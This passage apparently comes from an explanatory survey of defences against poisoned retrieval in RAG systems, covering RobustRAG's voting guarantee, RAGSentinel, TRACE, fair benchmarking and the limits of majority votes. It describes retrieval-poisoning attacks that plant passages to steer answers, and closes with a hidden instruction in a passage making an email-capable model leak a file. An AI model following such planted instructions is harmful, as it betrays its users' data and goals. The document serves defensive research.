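Another approach limits the effect of each planted passage that gets through. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into small groups. The language model answers the question once for each group, using only the passages in that group. If six passages form three groups of two, one planted passage can affect only one of the three answers. Larger groups let the model combine more evidence, but they leave fewer separate answers to compare.

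The system then has to combine answers in free text. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer, but a program that compares whole sentences would count them as two. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and gives the frequent ones to the model, which writes the final response without seeing the passages. A second version combines the probabilities the model assigns to each next token.

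On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, even if the attacker knew the question, the model and the defence. The main tests allowed one bad passage out of ten. The other answers aren't necessarily wrong under attack, but they have no such guarantee. In tests with actual attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

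A simple vote shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose the model answers once for each passage and the system picks the most common answer. The leading answer has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$, and an attacker controls *m* of the passages. In the worst case, all *m* would otherwise have supported the leader and now support the runner-up. The leader then has $n_1 - m$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2 + m$. The leader stays ahead if $n_1 - m > n_2 + m$, which is the same as

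$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

If an answer leads by 7 votes to 2, two bad passages can cut that to 5 votes to 4, but three can make it lose by 4 votes to 5.

The factor of 2 arises because a retriever that returns a fixed number of passages drops a genuine passage for each planted one it returns. The condition also works in reverse, so if an operator sees a vote of 7 to 2 and knows that at most two of the passages are bad, replacing the bad ones with honest passages would not change the winner.

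### When correct votes don't match

The guarantee depends on the software counting equivalent answers as the same. In an invented example, not taken from the studies, a user asks for Larkfield's revenue in calendar 2024 and the system reads nine passages. Four give the correct amount as $438 million, three give the same amount as €405.6 million, and two give $412 million, the figure for the year to June. Software that compares the text splits the seven correct votes between two answers. The leading answer is then only one vote ahead, so the guarantee no longer covers even one bad passage.

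If the attacker changes one passage from dollars to euros, €405.6 million wins by 4 votes to 3. This does no harm by itself because the two amounts are equal, but splitting the correct votes also helps the wrong answer, $412 million. An attacker must change three passages to make it win when the software counts the seven correct votes together, and only two when it counts dollars and euros separately. If one vote moves from each correct form to the wrong figure, $438 million has 3 votes, €405.6 million has 2 and $412 million has 4.

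Dates can cause the same problem, since one passage may have "1 July 2023" and another "7/1/2023". Keywords solve it only when the answers share a distinctive word. Xiang and colleagues list "Sagarmatha", the Nepali name for Everest, as another valid answer, but it shares no word with "Mount Everest". The two forms of Larkfield's revenue share only the word "million", which is not distinctive.

Converting the amounts to one currency before counting would avoid the split, but matching them too loosely would combine votes for different amounts. If the software treated amounts within 10% as equal, it would add the two votes for $412 million to those for the correct amount and report nine votes in agreement.

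### Removing passages that differ from the majority

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the majority, but it compares passages instead of answers. An encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage. The change in its internal numbers partly reflects what the passage claims. The system subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of the rest, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages. A minority of extreme passages can't move this point far. The system keeps the passages closest to the majority, at most half of the total, and gives them to the language model in one prompt.

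Quan and colleagues prove that no planted passage gets past the filter if two main conditions hold. The planted passages must be fewer than half of those retrieved, and the genuine ones must lie close together and far enough from the planted ones. An operator can't check the second condition without knowing which passages are planted, so they can't use the proof to certify the answer to a particular question.

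They compared several defences with one planted passage among ten. The table shows the results with the model Mistral-7B.

| Method | Correct without an attack, Natural Questions | Attack succeeds, Natural Questions | Correct without an attack, HotpotQA | Attack succeeds, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 11% | 57% | 30% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 18% | 68% | 17% |
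| RAGSentinel | 69% | 4% | 68% | 9% |

RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, probably because HotpotQA questions need facts from several documents and RobustRAG answers from each part of the evidence separately. It took about 3 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 1 second for RAGSentinel and half a second without a defence.

Quan and colleagues describe RAGSentinel's accuracy as competitive, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B and no attack, correct answers fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. With four planted passages out of ten, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. Honest passages were still the majority, so the distance conditions must have failed.

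In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose another way to combine retrieved texts and give a proof of its robustness. They argue that existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the subject.

### Comparing defences fairly

Researchers who propose a defence also choose the settings for its competitors, and this can decide the ranking. In Munir and colleagues' main comparison, RobustRAG answered 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly under attack. When they tried other settings on 30 questions, the figure rose to 66.7%, with an attack success rate of 3.3%. They then dropped any claim that their own defence, TRIS, resists attacks better than a well-tuned RobustRAG. Their remaining argument is that TRIS makes fewer calls to the language model, normally one per question in its default version, compared with 31 to 36 for RobustRAG.

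Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested other researchers' defences, along with a simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence. They adapted the defences to a common setup with Llama 3 8B and five retrieved passages. For each question, they saved the model's answers with and without a planted passage, each with the defence on and off. Comparing these four answers shows which errors a defence prevents and which it introduces.

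With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others, so 60 of 100 responses still contained it. When the researchers read the 40 responses that changed, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

The ranking can therefore depend on how a test counts success, as it does in the results for Natural Questions. A language model judged which responses endorsed the false answer.

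| Defence | Responses containing the false answer | Responses endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Keyword counts, adapted from RobustRAG | 42 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| TrustRAG | 46 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Instruction to be careful | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The keyword method ranks first when mentions are counted, but TrustRAG ranks first by a wide margin when endorsements are counted instead. Instructing the model to doubt its sources made results worse on both measures. The instruction doesn't identify the false source, and it may have led the model to doubt the genuine ones.

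Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieval scores show unusual patterns. A detector stopped 59 of 60 responses containing the attacker's answer when one passage was planted, but none when five were. A single planted passage may stand out from four genuine ones, but when all five are planted, there are no genuine passages to compare them with.

### Tracing the source of an answer

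If defences fail to stop a false answer, the operator needs to find the text that caused it. When a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics uses a language model to identify which retrieved documents support it. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces the answer to particular characters, because identifying only the document can obscure the few words that mattered. If someone has changed one name in a long article, the operator can then correct the name and keep the rest. Needle-in-RAG doesn't block attacks itself.

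*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that looks for the attacker's answer before the system responds. TRACE measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:", which requires access to the model's parameters. It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, then looks for influential words that recur in several passages. It tests these candidates with a second round of measurements before raising an alarm.

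With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88.1% of PoisonedRAG's attacks and raised a false alarm on 13.2% of ordinary questions. With more sensitive settings, it identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and over 70% on HotpotQA. It took about 1.2 seconds per question with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics.

Most of TRACE's alarms would be false if attacks were rare, as Chen and colleagues point out. If attackers targeted 100 of 100,000 questions, TRACE would detect about 88 of the attacks and raise about 13,100 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. An operator could use the alarms to select answers for closer inspection, but not to block answers automatically.

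TRACE can also mistake agreement among genuine passages for an attack. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, its false alarm rate was 39.2%, and most of these alarms named the correct answer as the attacker's target. RobustRAG treats such agreement as a reason to trust an answer. TRACE can miss an attack that plants a single document, because nothing recurs across documents. RAGForensics could still examine that document once a user had noticed the error.

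If the system has recorded where each document came from, an operator who finds a planted document can check everything else from the same source. Patil assumes that without such records there is almost no chance of identifying who planted a document.

### Agreement, authorship and truth

A vote among sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. If a system counted every article from the Chinese promotional network as a separate vote, it could confirm the network's ranking of road bike makers. Counting ten newspapers that reprint one agency report has a similar effect, even though the copying is honest. Software can merge near-identical texts before counting, but a language model can easily reword each copy to avoid this.

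Xiang and colleagues assume that a search engine will return only a few bad pages, because an attacker can't easily take over all the top results. This is reasonable for a well-covered subject, but less so for an invented brand or a question that few pages answer. A vote also couldn't have recovered the truth in PoisonedRAG's main experiments, because nearly all the retrieved texts were planted.

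Majority voting also favours old information. In the days after Martín Vizcarra became president of Peru in March 2018, most pages still named his predecessor, Pedro Pablo Kuczynski. If seven retrieved pages named Kuczynski and two named Vizcarra, the vote would give the wrong answer, and the guarantee would protect that answer against any two further corrections. Giving newer pages more weight would help if the dates were reliable, and a signature that covers the date would stop an outsider from changing the date.

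A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a text and that nobody has altered it since. The text can still be false, or it can be true but cover the wrong period, as Larkfield's accounts would for a question about calendar 2024. A vendor of promotional articles could sign all of them. The operator still has to decide which publishers to trust and on which subjects.

Each guarantee also applies only to the outcome its proof covers. RobustRAG's proof covers the quality of the final answer when the number of bad passages is limited. If the model that reads each passage could also send email, an instruction hidden in one passage might make it leak a file before the system counted any votes.
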